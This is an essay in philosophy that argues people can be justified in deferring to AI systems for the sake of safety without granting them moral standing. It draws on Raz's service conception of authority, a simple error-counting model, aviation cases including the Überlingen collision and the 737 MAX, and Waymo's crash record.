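# Deferring to AI decisions for the sake of security, without holding that AI has moral standing

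## What deference, practical security and moral standing are

People defer to machines in small ways every day. A driver is going home at night on a road she has used for years when her navigation app switches, without explanation, to a route that takes fifteen minutes longer. The road ahead looks clear and she wants to stay on it, but she turns off because the app has kept her out of floods and closures before, and she would rather lose fifteen minutes than sit in a stalled car.

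Most people would call it sensible to follow an app's directions home, and few would take doing so as a sign of respect for the app. AI systems now also make or shape much more important decisions, and people often do better by following them than by acting on their own view. Is the protection people gain enough to justify deferring, or does it make sense to defer only to something that deserves respect?

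The instrumental account holds that people are justified in deferring to an AI system because of what it protects, whatever the system is. If this account is right, people could hand over many decisions without settling whether AI systems have minds or interests. The respect-based account holds that people have good reason to replace their own decision with the system's only if something in the system deserves respect. If that account is right, either people owe these systems more than they suppose, or they should defer to them less.

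Either side can easily win this argument by switching between senses of "defer", "respect" and "security", so these words need clear definitions.

### Deference

Deference is acting on another's decision in place of one's own judgement. Someone who merely counts the decision as one more piece of evidence isn't deferring. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls the kind of reason involved "pre-emptive". *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, by the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2007), explains that a pre-emptive reason replaces other reasons rather than being weighed alongside them.

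Suppose the driver weighs her reasons. The clear road and her wish to get home are reasons to stay, the app's route is a reason to turn off, and she turns off because the app is usually right. She is taking advice, and one more reason to stay, such as a child waiting up for her, might have changed her decision. A driver who defers instead leaves her own impression of the road out of the decision, though she may still believe the road is clear. She would still brake if the route led down a boat ramp, because a pre-emptive reason displaces some reasons and leaves others in place. A passenger couldn't tell the two drivers apart on a single night like this one, but over many nights the advice-taker would override the app whenever her own impression was strong enough.

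Even blind advice differs from an order, because advice refers to a reason that already exists, while an order purports to create one. In Darwall's example, someone urges you to take your medication and says only "Trust me". You may not see why you should, but if the medicine would do you good, you already have a reason to take it. The driver's case has features of both. If there is a flood, it was a reason to turn off before the app displayed anything, as with advice. But she lets the app's route settle the matter, as a private lets an order settle it.

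Darwall gives some reason to think that mixture is coherent. He imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet and treats the rule against it as pre-emptive, but denies that he is accountable to anyone for following it. Darwall thinks this man has missed something important about morality, but does not think he is confused. So a reason can pre-empt others without anyone having the authority to demand compliance. This only partly supports the instrumental account, because the man follows a rule, while the driver follows a decision that something else has made.

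Using a tool is also different from deferring to it. A baker who weighs flour uses the scale instead of guessing the quantity, but she has already decided what to bake and how much flour it takes. A person defers to a machine when its output settles a question about what to do that she would otherwise have settled herself. She can use and defer to the same device. The driver uses the app when she checks her arrival time, and defers to it when she follows its directions off the road she would otherwise have stayed on. Some cases will be borderline, and it matters little how they are classified.

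Giving in to a threat can also look like deference. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), contrasted law with a gunman who demands money. The victim is obliged to hand it over but has no obligation to. Darwall develops the contrast with a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups and reminds him that disobedience means detention. If she has the authority to give the order, the private has a reason to obey whether or not he could avoid the punishment. Without that authority, the same threat would give him a reason to obey only while it lasted.

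The gunman's victim still uses his own judgement, so he is not deferring. He weighs his money against his life in a situation that the gunman has made worse. If he notices that the gun is a toy, he can walk away. The driver, by contrast, has the same reason to follow the app even after she learns that it cannot punish her for staying on the road.

### Moral standing

Something has moral standing when people can wrong it, so that its interests or claims count for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Respect* (2003) describes this as mattering morally in one's own right. For example, a man who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, but if he kicks his neighbour's car, he wrongs the neighbour, not the car.

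Moral standing is easy to confuse with three other properties because adult humans often have all four. One is moral agency, the capacity to act on moral reasons and to answer for what one does. Infants have moral standing without moral agency, since people can wrong them very badly.

Second-personal standing, Darwall's term, is the authority to make demands of others and hold them accountable for meeting them. In his example, a man has stepped on your foot. You might get him to move by letting him see that you are in pain, which gives him a reason that anyone able to relieve the pain would share. Or you might demand that he move. He can accept the demand as a reason only if he also accepts your authority to make it and your right to complain if he doesn't move. An infant can give people reasons of the first kind but cannot hold anyone to account, though adults can do so on its behalf.

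Practical authority is narrower still. It is the power to give others reasons, usually duties, to act by directing them to do so. A reviewer of Darwall's book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, isolates it with the example of a sergeant in the Red Army and a private in the White. The sergeant is a person, the private can wrong her, and she can rightly demand that he get off her foot, but her order to do push-ups gives him no reason to do them. On Darwall's definition, a person has practical authority over you only if you are accountable to that person for complying. Drivers are not accountable to a navigation app for missing a turn, so by that definition the app has no authority over them, however wise they are to follow it.

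Whether an artificial system could have moral standing depends heavily on what one thinks standing rests on. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists competing views about a related and more demanding status, that of a person to whom others owe respect. Some philosophers reserve it for human beings, or for those human beings who can themselves respect persons. Others extend it to any being capable of rational activity or sympathy, any moral agent, or any being that can take part in certain social relations, and on those views sophisticated robots might qualify. Several of the same views may exclude very young children, which many readers will count against them. According to the instrumental account, the driver, and people with far more at stake, can have good reason to defer while the question of AI standing remains open.

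### Respect

Darwall's "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977) starts from a puzzle that Lingle quotes in *Rethinking Respect*. Moralists hold that everyone is entitled to respect, yet people also think that a person can deserve it or fail to. Darwall argued that both can be true because the word covers two attitudes. Recognition respect means giving something its due weight in deciding how to act, and people owe it to every person whatever that person's merits. Appraisal respect is esteem for an excellence and varies with performance, so someone can think badly of a person and still respect that person's rights.

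Recognition respect need not be moral. Its objects include laws, institutions and dangerous things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Darwall remarks that we do not respect the law in the way a fighter respects his opponent's left jab. Stephen Hudson's 1980 classification is more useful for machines because it sorts respect by the feature of the object that warrants it.

| Hudson's kind | Example | What it involves |
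|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Thinking highly of a colleague as a scholar | A favourable judgement against some standard |
| Obstacle | A climber's respect for the weather | Taking account of something that could defeat one's ends |
| Directive | Respecting the terms of an agreement | Intentionally complying with a guide to action |
| Institutional | Rising when a judge enters | Following the rules for conduct towards a role or symbol |

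Only evaluative respect centrally involves a favourable attitude. Respecting an obstacle or a directive implies nothing about the worth of its source. A climber can respect the weather without admiring it, and a tenant can respect a lease drawn up by a landlord he despises.

Anyone who knowingly follows an instruction shows it directive respect, as a driver does by following a route. If the respect-based account required only this, it would be true of every case of deference. For the account to be informative, "respect" must mean respect for the system itself, either as something whose claims count morally or as something with an excellence worth esteeming.

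If esteem is for skill, an AI system earns it by being reliable. Reliability is also what makes the system protective, so the esteem and security accounts recommend deferring to much the same machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia reads Darwall's appraisal respect more strictly, as concerned with a person's character or with traits that bear on moral agency, and a navigation app has neither. Lingle doubts that a high opinion of someone amounts to respect. In one of her cases, Stony admires Saint's virtues and accepts that her judgements of him are generally correct, but he takes them as he would a maths tutor's corrections, with no pleasure at her approval and no shame at her disapproval. Lingle denies that Stony respects Saint, arguing that to respect someone is to value their perspective enough to want to see things from it.

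Lingle's account is one of several proposals, and she says the full case for it still has to be made. But Stony's attitude resembles the way many people regard software they have learned to rely on. If she is right about him, a person can believe that a system is nearly always correct, and act on that belief, without respecting the system.

A person's conduct also doesn't establish their attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a teenager who disdains adults but treats a friend's parents with perfect courtesy to get the car. Someone who does everything an AI system directs may esteem it, fear it or give it no thought.

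### Practical security

Practical security is dependable protection of lives, interests and plans against serious harm, treated as a reason for action. Each part of this definition addresses a dispute about what "security" covers.

The political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, separated an objective sense of security, the absence of threats to values one has acquired, from a subjective sense, the absence of fear that anyone will attack them. A country can feel more or less secure than it is. After the First World War, France asked for additional guarantees because it considered its position exceptionally dangerous, but other powers in the League of Nations suspected hysteria and wanted a calmer assessment. Wolfers thought the United States had made the opposite error by neglecting its security after both world wars. He also conceded that nobody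 can objectively measure the chance of a future attack, only estimate it, well or badly.

Deference has to be justified mainly by objective security, because a machine that soothed its users but protected them from nothing would give them security only in the subjective sense. Fear still matters. In *Safety and security*, an essay that began as a lecture in 2006, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats the reduction of fear as an element of security in its own right, because fear can cripple a life even when the danger is slight. He admits that this raises an uncomfortable question about what to do if a frightened public will calm down only when the government locks up innocent people.

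Waldron's main target is what he calls the pure safety conception, on which being secure just means being alive and unhurt and likely to stay so. He thinks it leaves out too much. People who escape attack by cowering in sealed rooms are safe, but no one would call them secure, since they have lost the way of life they wanted safety for. More importantly, people want assurance. They make plans, raise children and take up careers because they expect to be safe, and surviving unexpectedly, by luck, gives them no basis for doing so. Waldron finds this idea in Jeremy Bentham, who argued that expectation joins the separate moments of a life into a whole. *Moral Security* similarly argues that pure safety accounts confuse security with survival.

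In the definition, "dependable" refers to assurance, which requires more than a good record. Suppose the app has kept the driver out of every flood for three winters, but only because its errors happened to fall on dry nights. She has been safe, but she could not sensibly have planned around that safety, even if she felt she could.

People also give up other things for security. David Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, redefines Wolfers's objective sense as a low probability of damage to acquired values, which covers earthquakes as well as enemies. He says anyone who invokes security ought to specify whose security, for which values, how much of it, against what threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period. In his example, a high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may protect a man from his neighbours this year, but befriending them might do better in the long run.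 He also rejects the argument that security must come first because nobody can enjoy anything else without it, since the same is true of breathable air, water and food. Once people have a fair amount of any of these, including security, a little more is worth less to them, and they reasonably trade some of it for other things. So a defender of the instrumental account has to show how much protection a given instance of deference provides and what people give up for it, including their own say in the decision.

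Baldwin's question about threats matters most with AI, because "security" is used in at least three ways in that context. One is protection by the AI system against a hazard in the world, as when the app keeps the driver off a flooded road.

Deferring to AI can also protect people from other people's power. In a valley where the family that controls the sluice has always decided who gets water in a dry summer, the other farmers might prefer to have a machine allot it, even if the machine were no better at farming, because they would no longer have to stay in the family's favor.

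The last use is protection from the AI system itself. If a system could do people serious harm, they might comply to avoid provoking it, or in the hope of good treatment later. This case is much closer to Hart's gunman than to the driver, and calling both this and the driver's case "deferring for the sake of security" hides the difference.

The same arrangement can improve security in one of these uses and worsen it in another. Waldron quotes Thomas Hobbes, for whom a man may count himself secure when the sovereign's power would deter any violence he can foresee against himself. Taken literally, this means that a subject who foresees violence from the sovereign is not secure, because the sovereign's power does not deter the sovereign. The farmers in the valley could be in the same position if the machine's allotments became impossible to challenge.

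### Standing without deference, deference without standing

Four familiar examples suggest that moral standing and reasons to defer do not always occur together.

| | People have reason to defer to it | People have no reason to defer to it |
|---|---|---|
| **It has moral standing** | A competent surgeon, on how to operate | An infant |
| **It has no moral standing** | A chess engine, on which move to play | A stone |

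The infant's interests weigh heavily with its parents, and its crying gives them reason to get up at night. But they decide what to do about it, and the infant has made no decision for them to adopt. The stone is the remaining case, with neither moral standing nor anyone deferring to it.

The surgeon has both properties, but they have little to do with each other. The patient in the next bed has the same moral standing, yet nobody should follow his views on where to cut. If the surgeon turns up drunk, she keeps her standing but loses her claim to be followed. Her competence gives people reason to defer to her about the operation, while her standing gives them other reasons, such as a reason not to lie to her.

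Few people think a chess engine can be wronged, yet a player who wants the strongest move has good reason to choose the engine's move over her own, even when she can see nothing wrong with hers. A defender of the respect-based account might reply that she is only using a tool, as a baker uses a scale. That seems hard to defend if she had settled on one move and plays another because the engine ranked it higher. A better reply is to accept the example but point out that the player chose the game and its aim, she can switch the engine off, and a lost game harms no one. The example shows that reasons to defer and moral standing are conceptually separable, but not that people are justified in deferring to something without standing when the decision concerns their safety or someone else's.

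## When following a machine does better than judging for oneself

Defenders of the instrumental account can argue for that further claim in five steps.

1. People have reason to prevent serious harm to themselves and others.
2. For some range of decisions, following a system's decisions prevents more of that harm than acting on one's own judgement.
3. Within that range, no value in deciding for oneself outweighs the gain in protection.
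4. None of these premises mentions the system's interests, its dignity or anything people might owe it.
5. So people can be justified in deferring to a system whether or not it has moral standing.

Few people will deny that they have reason to prevent harm, and none of the premises is about the system's moral standing. The open questions are whether following the system protects people better, and what they lose when they stop deciding for themselves.

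A defender of the claim about protection has to show that deferring to a machine does better than treating its output as advice, not just better than ignoring it. A person with a good navigation app obviously does better by deferring to it than by ignoring it, but she could also consider each route it suggests and make the final decision herself.

### Raz's service conception

Most of the argument comes from Joseph Raz's theory of authority. In his 2006 essay *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate when it helps the people under it do what they already had reason to do.

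The central test is the normal justification thesis, which *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) quotes before attacking the theory. Under this thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the second would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by accepting the first's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The driver has reason to get home alive and reasonably soon. If she would do that better by following the app than by judging the roads herself, her case passes the test.

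Whether deferring does better than judging for oneself varies from person to person. In Raz's example, a pharmacologist need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe to take, because she knows more about drug safety than the legislators do, but she should defer in fields where she is as ignorant as anyone else. Likewise, a hydrologist who lives on the flood plain might have no reason to defer to an app that her neighbours should follow.

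According to the dependence thesis, directives should reflect reasons that already apply to the people directed. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, takes this to mean that the authority must itself try to weigh those reasons, which a navigation app may be unable to do in any serious sense. Raz's wording is looser, and engineers can satisfy it by making the app compute routes from floods, closures and travel times. If the company instead sold routes to advertisers, and the app led drivers past whichever shops had paid, its routes might be safe for years, but only while those shops happened to be on high ground.

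Raz's pre-emption thesis makes this a theory of deference rather than of good advice. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, compares it to the legal doctrine that parties cannot reopen a case once a competent court has decided it. In her example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The ban gives a member a reason to leave her inflatable slide at home. It also gives her an "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason not to act on the considerations that the ban replaces, such as her wish to use the slide, however strong.

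The premise about the value of deciding for oneself comes from Raz's independence condition, which says that an authority is legitimate only on matters where it is better to get things right than to decide unaided. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by letting the board decide about them, but Placani allows that the condition might fail for someone who saw the decision as an important exercise of autonomy. Kirby explains that Raz cared about this because people partly create their own lives by choosing projects, commitments and relationships. If someone else chose a person's career for her, she would lose part of what makes it hers, even if the choice was excellent. Most people don't shape their lives in this way by deciding whether to avoid a flooded road.

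Placani also argues that the two values may have no common measure, so people can't always tell whether the condition holds. This is a problem for the instrumental argument, which assumes that one value can outweigh the other. A cancer patient may care about both surviving and choosing how to spend the time she has, and have no way to weigh one against the other. The problem is much less serious for a pilot with sixty passengers, because his interest in deciding for himself can't count for much against their safety.

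Someone might still object that a rational person should never hand over her judgement. In a passage Kirby quotes, Raz likewise held that reason never justifies giving up the right and duty to act on one's own judgement, all things considered. But he thought a person uses that judgement when she recognises an authority, just as when she takes advice or relies on technical devices. He was not claiming that a device could be an authority, and Darwall objects that passing Raz's test doesn't give even a person the authority to demand anything. The instrumental argument depends only on the weaker claim that people have reason to follow the machine.

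On Kirby's reading of Raz, neither respect for an authority nor consent to it can generally justify one that fails the service test, though either can tip the balance in marginal cases. So a defender of the respect-based account has to explain why helping people do better by their own reasons isn't enough to justify an authority, rather than simply add a condition to Raz's theory.

### Counting the errors

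Whether deferring beats taking advice depends partly on how often each party is wrong, and a simple example helps. Suppose a person makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. She would get 100 wrong on her own and the system would get 30 wrong. Their errors are independent, meaning that the system is no more likely to fail on the decisions she gets wrong than on the others. On average, the decisions divide like this:

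| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 873 | 27 |
| **Person wrong** | 97 | 3 |

She and the system disagree in 124 decisions, and the system is right in 97 of them. She is right 90 per cent of the time overall, but only about 22 per cent when the system disagrees with her. This difference is easy to miss because people usually base their confidence in a decision on their overall record, which consists mostly of cases where nobody disagreed.

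Suppose she overrides the system in 40 of the disagreements, chosen at random. She will correct about 9 errors and introduce about 31, raising the total from 30 to about 53. She may feel that the system serves her well, because she still makes far fewer errors than she would alone, but she has lost about a third of its benefit. If she overrode it in every disagreement, she would be back at 100 errors.

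An override helps only if she is more likely than not to be right in that case. If she could pick 40 disagreements in which she was right 24 times, she would end up with 22 errors and do better than someone who always deferred. But she would need strong evidence to do so. If her evidence is independent of the system's, it has to be good enough on its own to make her right more than 97 per cent of the time, because the system is right 97 per cent of the time. The driver's impression that the road looks clear won't meet that standard, but a barrier across the app's route with water behind it probably will.

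The result doesn't depend much on assuming that the errors are independent. If engineers had trained the system on decisions by people like her, all 30 of its errors might be among her 100. They would then disagree only 70 times, and the system would be right every time. If their errors never coincided, they would disagree 130 times and the system would be right in 100 of those, so in either case overriding it at random would, on average, add more errors than it corrected.

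So far, all errors have counted as equally bad, but they rarely are where safety is concerned. Suppose deferring over the 1,000 decisions also carries a probability p of some rare failure that she would have avoided on her own, and that this failure is as bad as C ordinary errors. The expected harm from deferring is then equivalent to 30 + pC ordinary errors, against 100 for judging alone, so deferring is worse when pC exceeds 70. For example, if the failure is as bad as 7,000 ordinary errors, deferring is worse when the probability of that failure is above 1 per cent.

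In the driver's case, C could be enormous. If an ordinary error delays her by fifteen minutes and the rare failure shortens her life by forty years, C is about 1.4 million, and p must stay below about 1 in 20,000. This exchange rate is only rough. But a system could do much better than she does on ordinary nights and still be a bad one to defer to, because of a failure that would probably never show up in the thousand drives that led her to trust it.

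The same reasoning applies to her own judgement, since people also make rare, catastrophic mistakes. The relevant comparison is how much deferring raises or lowers the risk. Estimating such a small probability is a separate and difficult problem.

### Überlingen and the 737 MAX

Aviation has had to answer these questions in practice. The two systems described here follow fixed rules that engineers wrote and learned nothing from data, so they are not AI in the modern sense. They are still good tests of the instrumental argument, because nobody thinks they have moral standing and lives depend on the decisions involved.

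Large aircraft carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). If two equipped aircraft come dangerously close, their systems coordinate and issue each crew a "resolution advisory", typically a climb for one and a descent for the other. On the night of 1 July 2002, two such aircraft were converging at the same height near Lake Constance, on the German side of the Swiss border. As FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes, one was a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The other was a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots.

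A Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. They began descending within seven seconds, according to the aviation journalist David Learmount, who drew on the flight recorders and the controllers' tapes. Then TCAS advised them to climb. On the cockpit recording, one pilot points this out and another replies that the controller is guiding them down. They decided to keep descending, and seven seconds later the controller repeated his instruction, which may have strengthened their resolve. They also ignored an advisory to climb faster, which came eight seconds before the collision.

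The crew of the 757 had meanwhile received an advisory to descend, followed it immediately and told air traffic control. Both aircraft were now descending towards the same point. All 71 people on board the two planes died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the final report by BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency.

It would be unfair to blame only the pilots who ignored the machine. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the investigators criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, more widely than anyone else. They also found that the international rules on responding to advisories were ambiguous and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. Yet the designers of TCAS had provided for only one response. In the passage FlightGlobal quotes, the investigators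 explained that a crew must follow the advisory, even if that means departing from a controller's instructions.

The International Civil Aviation Organization's procedures now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

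This is close to a pre-emptive reason in Raz's sense. The advisory replaces the controller's instruction and the pilots' own impression of where the other plane is, but not their reason to avoid flying into a mountain. The case also strongly supports the instrumental account. The controller is a person whom the pilots can wrong and whose instructions they must ordinarily obey. Yet when those instructions conflict with TCAS, an electronic device, the pilots should follow TCAS because that gives the people on board the best chance of surviving.

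Coordination is another reason to defer, besides accuracy. The advisories come in pairs, one for each aircraft, and the 757's crew did what they should have done but died because the other crew did something else. The error counts above don't include this effect of one person's choice on another's outcome. A pilot who may weigh each advisory against a controller's word makes deference less safe for the crew coming the other way. Quigley distinguishes this "coordinative" case for authority from the "epistemic" one, which rests on knowing better. He argues that coordination alone can't make an authority legitimate, because a tyrant can also get people to act together. That seems right, but the need for coordination can make it more important to follow a system that is already reliable.

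Following the automatic system was dangerous on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS feature pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with that sensor reading far too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to bring it back up, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

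The Lion Air plane had shown the same fault the evening before, with a different crew. They switched off the motor that MCAS was using to move the tail surface, adjusted the surface by hand and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots also switched the motor off, but could not bring the nose up by hand.

None of these pilots was deferring to MCAS. It acted on the aircraft directly, and Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manuals before the first crash, so the accidents are not straightforward counterexamples to the instrumental argument. They show how a rare failure can differ from a run of ordinary errors. On nearly every flight MCAS did no harm, but when the sensor failed, the system repeated the same error every time it acted. Boeing later redesigned it to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they showed too steep an angle.

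The pilots' evidence also differed in the two cases. The Tupolev's crew had a controller's instruction that conflicted with the advisory, but the controller did not know about the advisory. The pilots of the 737 MAX could tell that their plane was diving, and they had other instruments that MCAS did not use. Evidence that is this strong and does not come from the faulty sensor can justify overriding even a system with an excellent record.

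Both lessons need adjusting before people apply them to modern AI. TCAS has one narrow job, and engineers can state in advance what information it uses and how it will respond. AI systems handle far more varied problems, and nobody wrote their rules line by line, so it is harder to say beforehand what information they lack. But people still have to choose between following the machine and overriding it, and in both aviation cases the right choice does not depend on what anyone owes the machine.

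### Should the system's decision replace one's own reasons?

Under Raz's theory, people should stop acting on certain reasons, and Quigley thinks this leads them to defer when they clearly shouldn't. He imagines a government that has sensibly divided its territory into districts during a pandemic and banned travel between them. A man's relative is ill and suffering without proper care a few streets away, in another district. The man could help with little downside. The government knows more than he does about pandemics and has made no obvious mistake, since it had to put the boundary somewhere. Quigley thinks the man should cross the boundary anyway.

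Raz makes an exception for experts, but this man isn't one. He has what Quigley calls "accidental expertise", a piece of information that bears on one application of a rule. Nobody can list such cases in advance. Another of Quigley's examples is the American public health agency's advice on masks in early 2020. The agency said masks were of little use to the general public while wanting to save them for medical staff, and people with no medical training could see that this was inconsistent.

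Raz allows people to disobey when an error is so clear that they can see it without going through the reasoning. He does not let them disobey whenever an error seems serious, because judging that often takes the very expertise they lack. Quigley replies that many errors are "suspicious", somewhere between obvious and undetectable, and that people naturally respond to a suspicious instruction by thinking about it. If Raz forbids them to act on what they conclude, they will knowingly make bad mistakes. If he permits it whenever something important looks wrong, he excludes very little of their own judgment.

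Quigley would replace exclusionary reasons with habits. He borrows Philip Pettit's example of a cowboy who rides beside a herd on a familiar trail and steps in only when something spooks the cattle. Similarly, a commuter takes her usual route without thinking until she notices roadworks. Once something prompts her to think, she may consider every reason. She may still decide to go along with the authority because she doesn't know enough to do better or doesn't want to weaken a good habit.

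The best reply is Raz's own argument from track records, which Quigley quotes. Raz considers a person who doesn't defer completely but treats the authority's reasons as 20 per cent stronger than they seem to her. He argues that when she still disagrees with the authority, she is left with her own higher rate of error. The figures above strengthen his point, because the person's error rate rises from its usual 10 per cent to 78 per cent when she disagrees with the system.

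Quigley answers that Raz assumes she has no other relevant information, but extra information is what makes a case suspicious. He suggests that she disobey only when she is, say, 75 per cent confident after taking everything into account, rather than 51 per cent. This would work well if her confidence were accurate. If she overrode the system 20 times and was right 15 times, the 30 errors would fall to 20. But if she feels equally confident in the 97 disagreements where she is wrong and the 27 where she is right, a higher threshold won't help her. Whether habits do better than pre-emption therefore depends on whether the things that make people suspicious of a system are signs that it is wrong.

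Überlingen is a hard case for Quigley. The Tupolev's crew received contradictory instructions from two sources they had reason to trust, which looks suspicious by any ordinary standard. They noticed the conflict, discussed it briefly and chose wrongly. But Quigley accepts that people sometimes have no time to deliberate. He sees a clear case for deference in the philosopher David Estlund's example of a flight attendant giving orders after a plane crash, so he needn't endorse what the crew did. He could also say that pilots should be trained until following the machine is a habit that a controller's voice doesn't interrupt.

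But suppose the interruption does happen, as it did that night. On Quigley's view, every reason then counts again, and the crew has about half a minute to work out which ones matter. Under a rule that excludes the controller's instruction, they still know what to do after noticing the conflict. That is a good reason to prefer pre-emption where time is short, the system's task is narrow and other people's safety depends on everyone doing the same thing.

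Where those conditions don't hold, Quigley seems to be right. The crew who landed the Lion Air plane safely did what his cowboy does, and the driver is surely better off with a habit of following her app than with a policy of excluding whatever she sees through the windscreen. This is only a small problem for the instrumental account, because a driver who follows the app out of habit is still acting on its decision in place of her own judgement, which is all that deference requires.

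*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) raises a different challenge, about what people should believe rather than what they should do. Lange accepts that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities, meaning sources much better placed than the user to know about some subject, but rejects "AI Preemptionism", the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons for belief. Human experts can overlook things too, but an AI system's impressive record may lead people to assume that it has already accounted for whatever they know. An opaque system also usually gives them no reasons to replace the ones they set aside. A doctor who drops her own reasoning about a scan and adopts an unexplained diagnosis no longer understands why she believes it.

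Lange proposes that people treat the system's output as one part of their total evidence. More exactly, he proposes that users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference if the question falls outside the field in which people have validated the system, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that the system's output plausibly does not reflect.

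A pre-emptionist can reasonably reply that the last step gives her most of what she wanted. When none of Lange's warning signs is present, the user adopts the output without balancing her own impression against it. Balancing them properly wouldn't change much anyway. A person who is right 90 per cent of the time, and who gives the correct weight to a system that is right 97 per cent of the time, will side with the system in every disagreement unless she knows something special about the case. Weighing and pre-emption lead to different decisions mainly when people have such knowledge or get the weights wrong. If people tend to overrate their own evidence, it is safer to tell them not to weigh it.

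Lange's exceptions also suit beliefs better than actions. A radiologist who disagrees with a system can suspend judgement and ask a colleague to look at the scan. The Tupolev's crew had a human authority who disagreed with TCAS, and under Lange's procedure they should have withheld deference if they thought him comparably reliable. But pilots can't withhold an action the way they can withhold a belief, because their plane keeps flying towards the other one while they decide.

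His exception for new evidence is more helpful. It covers the man with the sick relative, and it needn't lead straight to an override. Lange suggests that users can give the system the missing information and ask it to reassess. If the driver reports that a tree has fallen across the road, she can use what she knows without guessing what other information the app has.

Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. He says narrowly focused medical imaging systems come close if they have undergone rigorous clinical validation. If he is right, the instrumental argument may be sound but justify much less deference than people already show.

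He also worries that experts who always defer will lose their skills, and hopes that having to watch for exceptions will keep them in practice. Suppose that after some years of deferring the person would get 200 decisions in 1,000 wrong on her own, rather than 100. The system has not improved, but following it now saves her 170 errors instead of 70, so deference looks more justified. When she disagrees with the system, she is right only about 11 per cent of the time, down from 22. Deferring would now be worth it until pC exceeded 170, so she would have reason to accept a greater risk of catastrophe just because her own judgement had got worse.

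## Knowing that a system is reliable and staying able to stop

Nobody gives the driver figures like these. She has followed her app for three winters and has always got home, but on most of the nights when it sent her another way, she never found out whether the road she avoided was flooded. People who always defer to a system see what happens when they follow it and hardly ever see what would have happened if they hadn't. So their own experience is a poor test of the premise the instrumental argument most needs, that following the system protects them better.

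### Raz's knowability condition

In a passage that Placani quotes, Raz says that people can be subject to an authority only if they can know that it meets the conditions for legitimacy. They must be able to know that they will do better by following it, and that doing better on this matter is more important than deciding for themselves. Someone who obeys a good authority without being able to know this does so only by luck.

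Raz requires a reliable belief rather than certainty. People can reach one by reasonable inquiry, which should be more thorough the more they stand to gain. The condition also doesn't require them to understand how the authority reaches its decisions. Doctors knew for decades that aspirin relieved pain before anyone could explain why. Similarly, users who can't inspect an AI system can know that it works, provided someone has counted its failures properly.

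Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, wants more than this, arguing that if people cannot tell why a system acted, even its accurate decisions will seem arbitrary to them, which undermines its legitimacy. It is reasonable to demand explanations from a system that governs a public, but a driver who wants to avoid a flood needs less. *Lecture I* (2024), on the government of people by algorithms, raises the worry that the most powerful AI systems are inscrutable and come with no guarantees, and this does affect her. Users of such a system depend much more on other evidence of its reliability than pilots who follow TCAS do.

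Placani doubts that people can satisfy Raz's condition even with human authorities. One of her objections is that when a body passes Raz's test, people have a reason to accept that it is a legitimate authority, meaning to act as if it were one, but no reason to believe that it is. This may be a serious problem for Raz. It matters less to the instrumental account, which doesn't require the app to have authority. The driver only has to believe that she is less likely to drown if she follows the app.

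Two points that Placani borrows are more troublesome. The philosopher Ulrike Heuer holds that a false belief can explain or excuse an action but can't justify it. If an update broke the app last night, then on Heuer's view the driver who follows it into the water has an excuse but no justification. Philosophers who tie justification to a person's evidence will disagree, but they too will want to know what evidence she had. For the second point, Michael Bratman imagines a person who believes that a very tall ladder is stable but won't act on that belief until she has checked, because so much depends on it. Likewise, people might correctly believe that a system is reliable and still be wise not to rely on it yet.

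Placani also objects that Raz never says clearly what counts as getting things right, so people may be unable to tell whether an authority helps them do it. This isn't much of a problem when the decision is which route to take home. But if a council asks a system whether to spend its money on a flood wall or a clinic, its members may still disagree twenty years later about whether the answer was right, and in that case the system can't build up a record of right answers. Pre-emption can make checking harder, since people who set aside their own reasons also set aside what they would have used to check the decision, but they needn't check at the moment of acting. A driver can follow her app without question on the road and still compare it with other apps at home.

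### What a safety record can establish

The best evidence for deferring to a machine is a long record on a task that changes little, compiled by someone outside the company that makes the machine. Driverless taxis come close to having such a record, and their passengers defer to the car on every driving decision.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars covered about 50 million miles and were in 64 crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police. Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. Waymo's cars were also in 81 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury. The result varied by city,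 from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

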